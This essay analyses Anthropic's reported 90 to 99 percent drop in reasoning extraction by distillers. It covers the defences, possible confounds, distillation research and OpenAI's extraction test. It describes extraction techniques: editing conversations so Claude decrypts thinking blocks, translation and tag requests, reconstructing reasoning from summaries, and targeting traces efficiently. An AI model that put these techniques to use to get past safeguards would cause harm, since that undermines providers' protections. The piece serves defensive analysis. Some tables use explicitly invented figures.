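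Attribution takes time, which can distort a comparison between an old period and a recent one. If investigators linked half of a campaign's accounts to a lab within two weeks and the other half within three months, a count made two weeks after the later period ended would show a 50 percent fall even if the distillers had changed nothing. To avoid this, Anthropic would need to investigate both periods equally, or at least allow for the delay. It would have to be very severe to produce a 90 percent drop by itself, but it could easily account for a few percentage points of the drop.

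Anthropic could also run its newest detector over stored traffic from before the defences. This would apply the same test to both periods, and the old total would include extraction that earlier tools had missed. That would correct the error in the example where detection improved between spring and autumn. Extraction by methods that the newest detector misses would still go uncounted, and the check requires stored conversations. Anthropic's September report mentioned state-linked biology researchers who abused "ZDR", or zero data retention, an arrangement under which the company doesn't keep a customer's conversations. If distillers did the same, Anthropic would have none of their old conversations to check.

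A detector built on different principles might find what the main one misses. Zhang and colleagues reported that self-assessment had revealed large-scale misuse since June that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. This suggests that self-assessment could help check the count, but it also casts doubt on the baseline, because the older tools had missed large operations of some kind. Testers could also make a known number of extraction attempts, as OpenAI did in the benchmark that O'Shei (2026) describes in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. None of the press accounts reports that Anthropic used any of these checks to arrive at its 90 to 99 percent figure.

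On at least one occasion, Zhipu sent captured traces back through Claude for cleaning. This let Anthropic see reasoning that the lab had already obtained, whether or not a classifier had noticed the original extraction. A sharp fall in such return traffic would be useful evidence that less reasoning was getting out. But Zhipu could clean the traces with another company's model, or with its own, and the return traffic would then disappear even if the extraction continued.

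## Which defences, models and dates does the comparison cover?

In the October post, Anthropic credited the drop to "new methods". The methods started on different dates and protect different Claude models. Some run only on models that Anthropic released in September and October 2026, and those models never had an unprotected period to compare with the present.

According to Wallstreetcn's account of the post, Anthropic restricts how people can reuse Claude's reasoning, screens requests with the two-stage classifier, and makes repeated extraction attempts costly.

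### Limits on reusing Claude's reasoning

Many developers connect their software to Claude through Anthropic's programming interface (API). The software receives the full reasoning trace only in encrypted form, as a "thinking block". To continue a conversation, the software sends the block back with the earlier messages, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the list of tools Claude may use. Claude can then build on its earlier reasoning.

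According to Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking*, a user could get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning in a thinking block by editing the conversation before it. Moonshot and DeepSeek probably relied on the same weakness when they turned saved signatures back into text in new sessions.

Anthropic responded by checking the context of each returned thinking block. Suppose a coding assistant asks Claude to find a bug, receives an answer and a thinking block, and then sends a follow-up question. If it returns the same instructions, tools and messages with only the question added at the end, Claude reads its earlier reasoning and carries on. If anything before the block has changed, the API rejects the request with an error. Developers can have the API drop the block instead, and Claude then answers without it. Either way, Claude never sees the old reasoning together with the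 altered conversation.

Anthropic also limits which Claude models can read a block. According to the support article, this is meant to stop reasoning from passing from more advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards. Wallstreetcn reported that older models can't read newer models' reasoning, but release order doesn't fully explain the rule. Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after Fable 5.1 and still can't read Fable 5.1's blocks, according to the developer documentation, which is also titled *Preserved thinking*. When a model can't read a block, the API drops the block without an error. This limit is older than the context check. Anthropic wrote in its guide for developers moving to Fable 5 that all models except Fable 5 and its restricted twin, Mythos 5, ignored those two models' blocks. Fable 5.1 can read them, so the guide must date from before September.

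For some models, Anthropic ties encrypted reasoning blocks to the organisation that requested them. Wallstreetcn mentioned only Sonnet 5.5, but the current documentation also lists Haiku 5.5 and the two 5.2 models. If an unconnected organisation sends back one of these blocks, the API drops it. Anthropic wrote that this makes it harder for distillers to reuse harvested transcripts on new accounts after a ban. On most recent models, the API can also ignore blocks from another account that is no longer in good standing. A ban can therefore stop the API from using encrypted reasoning the account has already collected, as well as blocking its new requests.

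### Limits, charges and bans

The classifier handles direct requests for the reasoning, including the translation and text-tag requests described in the September report. Accounts that keep making such requests get tighter usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has also charged them for blocked requests.

Charging for blocked requests was a return to an older rule. In June, Anthropic stopped billing API users when Claude refused a request before writing any output. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback* stated at the time that these refusals also did not count against rate limits, the caps on how much an account can send in a given time. So for most of the summer, a distiller whose extraction request was refused this way could try another without paying or using up its rate limit.

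Anthropic currently bills for early refusals in three categories, including the extraction of reasoning. Wallstreetcn reported that Anthropic charges for these refusals only where the safeguard wrongly flags less than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests.

The charges for blocked requests are probably too small to deter a large company. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens, so a hypothetical blocked request of 10,000 tokens would cost ten cents. At that length, the roughly twelve thousand requests one lab made while looking for working techniques would cost $1,200. Usage limits are likely to be a bigger obstacle, because they slow the search however much money the lab has.

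Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts over distillation, some of them less than two hours after they began an attack. Wallstreetcn didn't say what period the total covers. Many of the bans may predate the new defences, because Anthropic had already linked nearly 50,000 accounts to distillers by June. The speed of the bans may matter more than their number, since an account running at the peak rate of Alibaba's accounts gets only about 70 exchanges in two hours.

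Enforcement was growing well before September. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year, according to its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026), up from 1.45 million in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). Those totals cover every kind of violation. Even 100,000 distillation bans would be less than one percent of the 11.4 million, so the increase is weak evidence about distillers.

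### Models and dates

The table combines Wallstreetcn's account of the October post with Anthropic's current documentation.

| Defence | Models | Start in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Context check for API accounts created from 31 August | Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | 1 September, with Fable 5.1 |
| Context check for all API accounts | Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | 9 November |
| Less capable models can't read the reasoning | Fable 5 and later Fable models, among others | Before September |
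| Reasoning tied to the requesting organisation | Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | 28 September at the earliest |
| Two-stage classifier | Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 | By 12 October |
| Tighter limits for repeat offenders | Works by account | By 12 October |
| Charges for blocked requests | Works by type of refusal | 24 September |
| Bans | Works by account | Before February |

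The context check applies to accounts created on or after 31 August, but it could have had no effect until the next day, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1. Anthropic did not run the check on Mythos 5.1, which was released alongside Fable 5.1.

Wallstreetcn named only Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 as having the check. Anthropic may have added Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 after the October post, or the article may have left them out.

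Anthropic's *Release notes* for its apps give the launch date of Fable 5.1, and a later instalment gives the dates for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The date for Opus 5.5 comes from the time stamp on Wallstreetcn's story about its launch. That time stamp is just after midnight on 23 September in China, when it was still 22 September in the United States.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Days on the market by 12 October |
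|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | About four months |
| Opus 5 | Before September | More than 41 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 41 |
| Opus 5.5 | About 22 September | 20 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 14 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | 5 |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November | Not yet released |

The comparison doesn't cover Fable 5.2 because the model launched four weeks after the post, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* for developers. Fable 5.2 has broader protections than earlier models. The context check applies to every API account, whatever its age, and Mythos 5.2 is the only other model Anthropic allows to read Fable 5.2's reasoning. The October figure could therefore understate how well Anthropic now protects its best public model, but the figure alone isn't enough to tell.

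### What "before" and "after" could mean

Anthropic dates the progress only to "recent months" in the opening of its post. In the sentence Reuters quoted, the comparison is with "before". Wallstreetcn gave no dates for either period and didn't report whether Anthropic compared the same models in both.

Fable 5.1 wasn't out in August, so nobody could have extracted reasoning from it then. If Anthropic compared only models that were available in both periods, such as Fable 5 and Opus 5, the result would reflect the classifier, the charges and the bans but would miss the context check almost completely. If it compared totals for all of Claude, the "after" total would include several models that the "before" total could not. Those totals would also cover models older than any in the tables, such as Opus 4.8, from which Zhipu took its traces in June.

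Anthropic's wording suggests that it measured the total drop across all of Claude. A total is more useful for judging how much reasoning is still getting out, because it includes distillers who change models, but less useful for judging whether a particular defence works. Anthropic could also have compared the first weeks of Fable 5.1 with the first weeks of Fable 5, to account for the rush to a new model, but nothing in the press accounts suggests that it did.

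The "after" period must be short. When Anthropic published the post, Sonnet 5.5, one of the models Wallstreetcn listed as having the classifier, had been out for 14 days, and the charges had applied for 18 days. In a period that short, the result could change a great deal if one campaign like DeepSeek's in July started two weeks earlier or later. This may be why Anthropic called its evidence "early".

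Launching defences on different models at different times can make a comparison more informative. If extraction from each model fell as soon as that model got a defence, while extraction from the others stayed level, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. Checking for this pattern requires separate daily figures for each model, which a single before-and-after ratio doesn't provide.

Even with daily figures, it would be hard to tell what caused a drop in September. Between 1 September and 7 October, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and three 5.5 models and brought back the charges. American agencies accused six Chinese companies on 8 September, and Anthropic named seven labs two days later. If extraction fell in mid-September, the labs might have been reacting to the accusations or to rules Anthropic had introduced two weeks earlier.

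### Could something else explain the drop?

Distillation campaigns can end without anyone stopping them, because a lab that has enough data for its next model has little reason to keep paying for more. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so it could follow the campaign from data collection to the model's launch. If Anthropic chose a busy period as its baseline, extraction would probably have fallen later whatever Anthropic did.

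In the September report, Anthropic attributed about 189.5 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu. Alibaba and Moonshot accounted for 174 million of them. If those two had simply finished collecting data, the total would have dropped by about 92 percent without any new defence. (These are exchanges, not reasoning tokens, so this is only a guide to how concentrated the activity was.) OpenAI was a target at about the same time. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published on 30 September, dates the first signs of an effort to extract protected reasoning from OpenAI's models to the first week of July.

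There is also evidence that distillers were still interested in Claude. Anthropic was turning away trillions of tokens of their traffic, blocking new kinds of extraction request, and banning accounts within hours of an attack. Some of this may have happened before September, but it is hard to reconcile with the labs having mostly stopped. The end of some campaigns could explain part of the drop, perhaps a large part, but probably not all of it.

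Distillers moving to newer models would also affect the comparison. MiniMax had earlier moved nearly half its traffic to a new model within 24 hours of its release. If distillers did the same in September, extraction from Fable 5 would have roughly halved even if its defences had not changed. In a comparison limited to older models, that fall would be wrongly attributed to the defences. A total for all of Claude would avoid this error because it would include the tokens extracted from the newer model.

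A switch on MiniMax's scale is too small to produce a 90 percent drop alone. But it would have moved distillers to the models with the context check, so their preference for the newest Claude may have made that check more effective. Distillers may also have moved to other companies' models, as Anthropic warned they would if the rest of the industry didn't build similar defences. In that case, extraction from Claude would really have fallen, and the defences might well have caused the fall, but the labs could still be collecting as much reasoning as before.

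The context check also left out many accounts, because on the models available in October it applied only to API accounts created from 31 August. Anthropic wrote that it started with new accounts because it saw the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse there. The check covers every account that resellers have opened since that date to replace a banned one, so it would have covered nearly all fraudulent accounts by October if most last only days or weeks. If many last for months, the check can't explain much of the drop, and the classifier and the bans, which also apply to older accounts, must have done more.

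Bans could have caused most of the drop. Cutting an account's life from a day to two hours reduces the data collected by about 92 percent if the distiller sends requests at a steady rate and doesn't open accounts any faster. In that case, the API checks would have contributed little. The drop would also be less secure, because a distiller who found cheaper accounts could undo much of it without getting past any technical protection.

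### A comparison that would separate the explanations

The cut-off date for new accounts would make a good natural experiment. On Fable 5.1, the context check applies to an account opened on 31 August but not to one opened the day before. Both accounts use the same model in the same weeks, with the same classifier and charges. Among accounts opened in the two weeks before and the two weeks after the cut-off, Anthropic could identify those that payment records or other independent evidence links to distillers, then compare what each group obtained from Fable 5.1. The table shows an invented result.

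| | Opened before 31 August | Opened from 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Successful attempts | 200 | 20 |
| Tokens extracted, at 5,000 per success | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

Here the newer accounts extracted 90 percent less, and the context check would be the obvious reason, since little else differed between the groups. If both groups had succeeded only 20 times, the check would have added nothing, and the classifier would be a more likely cause. The comparison would be most reliable in the first days of September, before distillers had time to react to the new rule.

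To find out how much of the drop came from bans and from campaigns ending, Anthropic would need to count attempts as well as successes. Both should reduce the number of attempts and leave the success rate about the same, while the context check and the classifier should lower the success rate. Bans and natural endings are harder to tell apart, but if a distiller abandoned an account, its activity would stop while the account was still open rather than when Anthropic closed it.

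Anthropic could also hold the attempts constant by having its own testers repeat the extraction requests it recorded in July, on the same model, with the new defences off and then on. No lab's plans could affect the result. The test would complement a count of real extraction, because it would measure only resistance to known requests and would miss the effect of bans. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, has separate headings for resistance to extraction and action against campaigns under the measurement of progress.

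### What the defences cost

Anthropic said it had given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. That scale is plausible, since Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have come to about 1.5 trillion tokens if they had averaged 10,000 each (an invented figure). The total must be partly an estimate, though, because Anthropic can count the tokens in a request it blocks but not those a banned account would have sent later.

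How much money this represents depends on the kind of token. At Fable 5.1's normal input price, a trillion tokens would bring in $10 million. But software that holds long conversations with Claude resends the same text many times, and Anthropic charges much less for text it has stored from an earlier request. LiteLLM, which makes software for routing requests to different AI models, lists that price as $0.25 per million tokens for Fable 5.1, so a trillion of them would bring in $250,000.

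The trillions can't stand in for the "before" total, since they count traffic that Anthropic refused and not the reasoning that distillers extracted.

Anthropic acknowledged that the industry's incentives discourage companies from building such defences. The defences are expensive, and a company that does nothing keeps the money distillers pay it.

The context check also creates work for honest developers. Many programs shorten a long conversation by replacing its early messages with a summary, which the context check treats as tampering. Anthropic expects this technique, called compaction, to be the most common reason for developers to change their software, and it now offers its own version that passes the check. Programs that insert reminders into earlier messages or change Claude's tools partway through a conversation may also need changes. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own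 apps don't have to do anything.

Developers who don't want to rewrite their software can let the API drop the affected blocks, but Claude may then write many more tokens, which they pay for. A developer who deletes a password or a customer's personal details from a conversation also has to remove every later thinking block, so Claude loses that reasoning. Developers who leave their conversations unaltered do get faster and cheaper replies, because Anthropic can reuse more of the text it has stored.

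Customers also pay for some requests that Anthropic blocks by mistake. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, a company that sends a million legitimate requests a month would have about 1,000 of them blocked. At ten cents each, those requests would cost the company $100, a tiny fraction of its bill.

The mistakes are unlikely to be spread so evenly. In its advice on refusals, Anthropic warns developers that the wording that triggers the block can be in a system prompt or a tool description, and gives the example of asking Claude to keep a running log of its reasoning. Such wording is sent with every request, so one developer might have almost all requests refused, and pay for them, while thousands of others never notice the classifier. Anthropic tells developers in this situation to change the prompt and, if Claude still refuses, to contact support. It doesn't recommend a fallback model.

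## Does taking less reasoning mean copying less of Claude?

Distillers collect reasoning tokens to build better models, so a 90 percent fall in the tokens they collect matters only if it makes those models worse. According to Wallstreetcn, Anthropic tested part of this link by training a student model on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8. The student scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with 71.8 percent when summarised reasoning replaced the full traces.

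The benchmark consists of 500 bug reports and feature requests from public software projects. For each one, a model must change the project's code so that a set of tests passes. The two scores correspond to 402 and 359 solved problems. A gap of 43 is too large to be explained by chance in which problems the benchmark includes. Randomness in training can also make two students differ, and only repeated training runs would show by how much.

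Opus 4.8 solves 88.6 percent of the problems, according to the Anthropic figures in Faros AI's *What engineering leaders need to know about Claude Opus 4.8*. If the test conditions were comparable, training on full traces instead of summaries roughly halved the gap between the student and its teacher, from 16.8 points to 8.2. That supports Anthropic's view that the hidden reasoning is worth protecting, but the student that learned from summaries still solved about four-fifths as many problems as Opus 4.8.

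This is a reason not to read the October figure as a measure of copying. Suppose a distiller had been getting full traces and now gets only summaries for the same questions. Anthropic presumably doesn't count summaries, since it gives them to every user, so the distiller's extracted reasoning tokens would fall by 100 percent, more than the top of Anthropic's range. Yet its student would lose only 8.6 points. A distiller whose accounts Anthropic had banned would lose the summaries too, and its student's score would fall further.

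### The missing starting score

Calculating how much of the benefit survives in the summaries requires the student's score from before any of this training. Wallstreetcn doesn't report that score, or a result for a student trained on Claude's answers alone. The table uses invented starting scores to show how much the starting score matters.

| Score before training (invented) | Gain from full traces | Gain from summaries | Share of the gain that summaries keep |
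|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 60.4 points | 51.8 points | 86 percent |
| 50 percent | 30.4 points | 21.8 points | 72 percent |
| 65 percent | 15.4 points | 6.8 points | 44 percent |
| 70 percent | 10.4 points | 1.8 points | 17 percent |

A model fresh from pretraining, which has only learned to continue text, would probably start at 20 percent or lower, because these tasks involve many steps of reading files, editing them and running tests. In that case, training on summaries would have produced most of the improvement that training on full traces did. If Anthropic started from a finished coding assistant, summaries could have produced very little of the improvement that full traces did.

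Training a student on answers alone would show how much the summaries contribute. If that student also scored about 71.8 percent, it would mean that the summaries added nothing and that the student trained with them learned everything from the visible code and actions. Hiding the summaries too would then achieve very little.

### What part of a trace is worth

Open models allow more complete experiments because anyone can read their full reasoning. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two open teachers. They had two other models shorten the traces to between 9 and 21 percent of their original length, keeping the essential steps, and then trained students of several sizes on the full traces, the shortened ones, or the answers alone.

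The table gives the percentage of test questions each student answered correctly, for three of the students. The students learned from the traces of the larger teacher, a Qwen model, through a training method that adjusts only a small set of added numbers. The two scores for shortened traces correspond to the two models that rewrote them.

| Student | Full traces | Shortened traces | Answers only |
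|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 86.2 | 83.0 and 81.5 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 65.7 | 62.0 and 62.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 52.8 | 50.6 and 50.0 | 39.0 |

Students trained on full traces scored higher in every comparison, with both teachers. But shortening the traces cut training tokens by 70 to 88 percent and lowered the students' scores by only 2 to 9 points. Anthropic's 8.6 points would be near the top of that range, though the tests are too different for a close comparison.

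Training on answers alone was much riskier. When Griot and colleagues adjusted the whole model instead of a small part, the Llama student fell to 18 percent and typically wrote two tokens per question. The answers were mostly single letters or numbers, so the student had learned to give a letter and stop. A student could learn far more from Claude's final reply to a coding request, which contains working code and often an explanation.

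The shortened traces are also better than what a leaky defence would let through, because the model that rewrote them had read the whole trace and could keep the useful parts. Griot and colleagues therefore cut off each of the Qwen teacher's traces at the length of its shortest rewritten version. The smaller students usually did worse with these fragments than with the rewritten traces, but the 9-billion-parameter Qwen student and a 20-billion-parameter student did about as well with either. So a fairly capable student could still keep most of its accuracy if a defence let through only the first tenth of every trace.

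These tests covered mathematics, science, medicine and common sense but not programming, and the value of reasoning seems to vary a good deal by subject. In *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026), removing the teacher's reasoning cut the student's mathematics score from 67.8 to 31.4 percent but did not affect its ability to write code. Anthropic, however, found a clear difference in coding. This may be because the finished code for a short exercise contains most of what a student needs, while SWE-bench Verified requires a long series of decisions about where to look and what to change. If so, the October figure is better evidence about the copying of Claude's work on long tasks than about the copying of its ability to write a short function.

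### Learning from what the teacher shows

Even on long tasks, a student can learn a lot without the teacher's hidden reasoning. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained small students on a teacher's actions and left the space for reasoning empty. When later allowed to reason before acting, the students reasoned in their own style but still acted like the teacher.

Before learning from a larger open model, a student model called Qwen3-4B completed 7 percent of the tasks in AppWorld, a test of everyday jobs in simulated apps. After training on the larger model's actions, it completed 18 percent. Short summaries of the larger model's reasoning raised that to 35 percent.

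Kopiczko and colleagues then used a closed teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, with only its visible outputs and the summaries that OpenAI's API returns. The same student's score rose from 7 to 48 percent on AppWorld and from 3 to 28 percent on SWE-bench Verified (from about 15 solved problems to 140).

The student's score of 28 percent shows that a model can learn a great deal about long coding tasks from a closed model's summaries and actions. The score is far below the 71.8 percent in Anthropic's experiment, but this student has 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by the standards of the labs Anthropic accuses. The result doesn't show how much better the student would have done with Luna's full reasoning, which OpenAI keeps hidden.

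A distiller who did the same with Claude would extract no protected reasoning. Preserved thinking wouldn't stop them, because they would have no reason to tamper with old conversations, and a classifier for extraction attempts would have nothing to detect. Only account bans and the detection of coordinated traffic would help.

### What happens after distillation

Labs usually keep training a student after it has learned from the teacher. In reinforcement learning, the student tries many problems with checkable answers, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that succeed. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers who test defences stop too early, before this stage. They make the same criticism of an evaluation by Anthropic, which may be an earlier account of the Opus 4.8 experiment.

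They first tested a defence called antidistillation sampling, which subtly alters a teacher model's outputs to make them worse training material. Right after distillation, a small student model trained on altered outputs did worse than one trained on normal outputs. After reinforcement learning, the two performed almost equally well, unless the alterations were heavy enough to ruin the teacher's own answers.

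Javaheri and colleagues' next experiment is closer to Claude's situation. They had a weak model reconstruct approximate reasoning from a teacher's summaries and answers, then trained students on the reconstructions. After reinforcement learning, these students had improved about as much as students trained on the full traces. That comparison used an open teacher, whose full traces they had, but they also tried the attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and on models from OpenAI and Google. They concluded that a defence is probably ineffective if it reveals enough to reconstruct the reasoning roughly. They disclosed the results to all three companies before publishing.

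If the same holds for large models, some or all of the 8.6-point gap could disappear by the time a lab releases its model. That is far from certain, because the students that went through both kinds of training had at most 3 billion parameters and were tested on mathematics. A small model that gets many easy problems wrong has plenty of room to catch up. Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computing power, which Chinese labs are short of. So even if hiding the full traces doesn't limit how good the student eventually becomes, it may make the student more expensive to train.

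Distillers can also adapt before training starts. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that nobody can say whether a defence works without describing the attacker it has to stop, including how many requests the attacker can send, how many different questions it has, and what the API lets it send and see. They also tested antidistillation sampling, using 5,231 school mathematics problems. An attacker who sent each problem once and did some simple clean-up of the replies got a much better student than the original evaluation had reported. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports that defences also look less effective against a student that gives more weight to the traces it can learn most from.

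Anthropic withholds reasoning and removes accounts instead of altering the text, so these results don't show that its defences fail. But a distiller who can get only a tenth as many traces can still choose which ones to get. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has a million questions and its student already answers 800,000 of them correctly. The lab used to collect a trace for every question, but now it can get only 100,000, so it uses them all on the 200,000 questions the student gets wrong. It has 90 percent fewer traces but still has them for half of those questions.

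### How much is 1 to 10 percent?

Whether the remainder is useful also depends on how large the total was. After Anthropic's February announcement, Nathan Lambert roughly estimated in Interconnects that Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, with MiniMax collecting most of them. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He compared this total with a training set of 20 billion tokens that he and his colleagues had used to teach Olmo 3, an open model, by example. He thought a set ten times larger would be very reasonable.

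| | Lambert's low estimate | Lambert's high estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Total collected | 150 billion tokens | 400 billion tokens |
| Left after a 90 percent fall | 15 billion | 40 billion |
| Left after a 99 percent fall | 1.5 billion | 4 billion |

After a 90 percent drop, distillers could still collect between about three-quarters of an Olmo-sized training set and two full sets, based on the low and high estimates. After a 99 percent drop, they would get 7.5 to 20 percent of one set. Where the drop falls within Anthropic's range could therefore determine whether distillers get a full training set or only a small supplement.

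The numbers in the table are illustrations, not estimates of what distillers now get. Lambert counted everything in Claude's replies, including code and final answers, while the October figure covers only reasoning. If half of each reply had been extracted reasoning (an invented share), every number in the table would halve. His total also covers two labs' campaigns up to February, which are not the baseline for the October figure. Alibaba's campaign from May to July had about nine times as many exchanges as those two together, so the later total could be much higher. It may not have risen as much as the number of exchanges, though, because an exchange in a coding session may be a single short step.

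Small amounts of reasoning can still be useful. The traces that Griot and colleagues collected from the Qwen teacher averaged around 7,100 characters, judging by the length of the shortened versions. At four characters per token, the whole set is roughly half a billion tokens, a third of the smallest remainder in the table. Their student models were small and the questions fairly easy. A lab training a leading coding model would want longer traces and many more of them.

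Labs don't train on everything they collect. Lambert wrote that most distillation uses a stronger model to process and refine existing data, and uses many tokens to get a few good ones for training. A lab that wastes fewer tokens may be able to collect far less data and still get the few it needs.

### Old data and other teachers

Anthropic's defences can't take back plain text that distillers have already saved. Suppose a lab had 100 billion tokens of Claude's output by the end of August and was adding 10 billion a month (both invented figures). Without the defences, it would have 160 billion six months later. If the defences cut the monthly amount by 90 percent, it would have 106 billion, about a third less. A 99 percent cut would leave it with just over 100 billion.

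The old data loses value as Claude improves, because a student can't learn from Opus 4.8 traces what only later models can do. The defences therefore matter most for the newest models. A lab that relies on its old data should fall further behind with each Claude release unless it finds another source.

Other companies' models are the obvious alternative for distillers. Anthropic warned that its own efforts could be futile if distillers switched to less protected models, and Zhipu was already using another American lab's model earlier in the year. In February, Lambert had expected something like this. He thought Claude was then unusually good at agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps, but expected this advantage to shrink within a few months. He noted that mathematics already had plenty of sources to distil from.

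Distillers who switched to another company's model wouldn't necessarily do less harm. One of Anthropic's main objections is that distillation produces models close to the frontier without equally strong safeguards, which could help people cause serious harm in biology or cybersecurity. A student model that learned to find software vulnerabilities from an OpenAI model would be just as dangerous as one that learned from Claude. The distillers would still be worse off if Claude was the better teacher.

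### How much does distillation through an API help?

How much this matters depends on how much distillation helps the labs that use it, which was disputed before the October figure. Anthropic believes that distillation lets companies imitate frontier abilities for a fraction of the time and cost, and that overseas labs have used it extensively to keep pace with American ones. If so, even the 1 to 10 percent that distillers still harvest deserves attention.

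Lambert was more doubtful. He called Anthropic's concern "very fair" but did not think distillation was crucial to the Chinese labs' later-stage training, or that anyone could easily express its effect in months gained. His main reason was that the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the student has to produce its own attempts. Producing them takes most of the computation, and a lab can't replace them with text from Claude. He also thought Chinese labs were clearly good at this kind of training, despite their shortage of chips.

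Lambert also made points on the other side. If a lab has no training system of its own for some skill, a quick round of distillation can bring a massive improvement. Buying a stronger model's outputs is also a way to get more computing power, which is attractive to a company that has money but can't buy enough chips. And a student model can surpass its teacher. He credited distillation inside Anthropic with much of the success of an earlier Claude Sonnet, which for a time was ahead of the larger Opus.

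The experiments by Javaheri and colleagues partly support both sides. In almost all their comparisons, reinforcement learning alone produced a better student than distillation alone, as Lambert's argument would suggest. But students trained with both did best. Distillation increased the range of problems a student could solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made it solve them more reliably. If this is right, a lab that is good at reinforcement learning has more use for a teacher's traces, because it can build on them, but it may not need very many.

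Lambert was writing before the much larger summer campaigns, but his argument about reinforcement learning doesn't depend on their size. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 experiment can't show whether he is right without the student's starting score. A student that started at 20 percent would have come close to Opus 4.8 mostly through imitation, whereas one that started at 70 would have gained most of its ability from earlier training, which would make Lambert's doubts look stronger.

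## Has anyone checked the figure, and how does OpenAI measure the same problem?

Anthropic estimated the 90 to 99 percent drop itself, from records that outsiders can't see. Reuters attributed the figure to the company, as did 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a 24 November article about OpenAI's defences. Anthropic had released models with broader protections by then, but the article still gave the October estimate and mentioned no outside review.

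The article describes a drop in the reasoning that distillers extract on Anthropic's own platform. If that wording follows the October post closely, the figure may leave out the cloud platforms that also offer Claude. A distiller who moved to one of them would then count toward the drop while extracting as much as before. The article's wording may also be a loose way of saying "from Claude".

Several other parties have some of the evidence. The cloud companies have records of the accounts that use Claude through them, and other AI developers may recognise the same distillers on their own services. With Anthropic's permission, outside researchers could try to extract reasoning themselves, which would give them a success rate but not the total amount distillers have obtained. The distillers know exactly how much they have obtained, but publishing the number would mean admitting to the campaigns.

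Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public two weeks after the post. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarizes the filing's main disclosures about China, which include distillation as a business risk but not the October figure. The figure may still appear elsewhere in the prospectus. Its inclusion would be some evidence that it is accurate, because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, but it wouldn't show that anyone had checked it. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged the filing's accuracy.

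### Anthropic's admitted limits and its interests

As Radar Digital reported, Anthropic doesn't know how long the results will last and has not yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attack on the full set of defences. These limits matter because the figure is based on only a few weeks. If a lab had begun another search through thousands of techniques in late September, it might not have finished by 12 October, and the number of extracted tokens would have stayed low until the search was done. A sophisticated distiller would also try to avoid notice, so Anthropic could have missed an attempt.

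Anthropic has obvious reasons to want a large drop. According to Zhou's summary of the filing, it warned investors that distillation could let competitors launch cheaper products and make its own models less distinctive. It also warned that it could face regulatory action and lose business even if it only seemed to fail to keep foreign state actors from misusing its technology. A drop of 90 to 99 percent is reassuring on both counts, and it helps justify the extra work and charges that the defences impose on honest developers.

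It is less clear whether a large figure serves Anthropic's policy interests. The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop noted that Anthropic repeated its call for stronger export controls when it announced the February campaigns. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reported that by July both Anthropic and OpenAI had pressed the US government to act on Chinese distillation as a threat to national security. A large fall helps that case by suggesting that Anthropic has done its part. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was already telling reporters in July that technology could help solve the problem, and sanctions look less urgent if a company can stop nine-tenths of the extraction by itself, so a smaller number might have served Anthropic better for lobbying alone.

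The defences also reduce Anthropic's paid traffic and make Claude more awkward to build on. In April, Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies have to trade off preventing misuse against giving customers easy access. Anthropic's willingness to accept this is decent evidence that it wanted to stop distillers and wasn't only after publicity. We can't infer much from it about whether the figure is right, since a company that has given up revenue for a defence has one more reason to find that the defence worked.

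### OpenAI's test

OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November 2026. "Adversarial distillation" is OpenAI's term for roughly what Anthropic calls distillation attacks. Besides enforcement figures, OpenAI reports results from an internal test in which AI models tried to extract protected reasoning from OpenAI's own models. The table shows the average share of attempts that succeeded, with the fall calculated from OpenAI's figures.

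| Reasoning the attackers sought | GPT-6 Astra, original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defences | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0 percent | 0.2 percent | 99.6 percent |
| From the current request | 22.9 percent | 0.9 percent | 96.1 percent |

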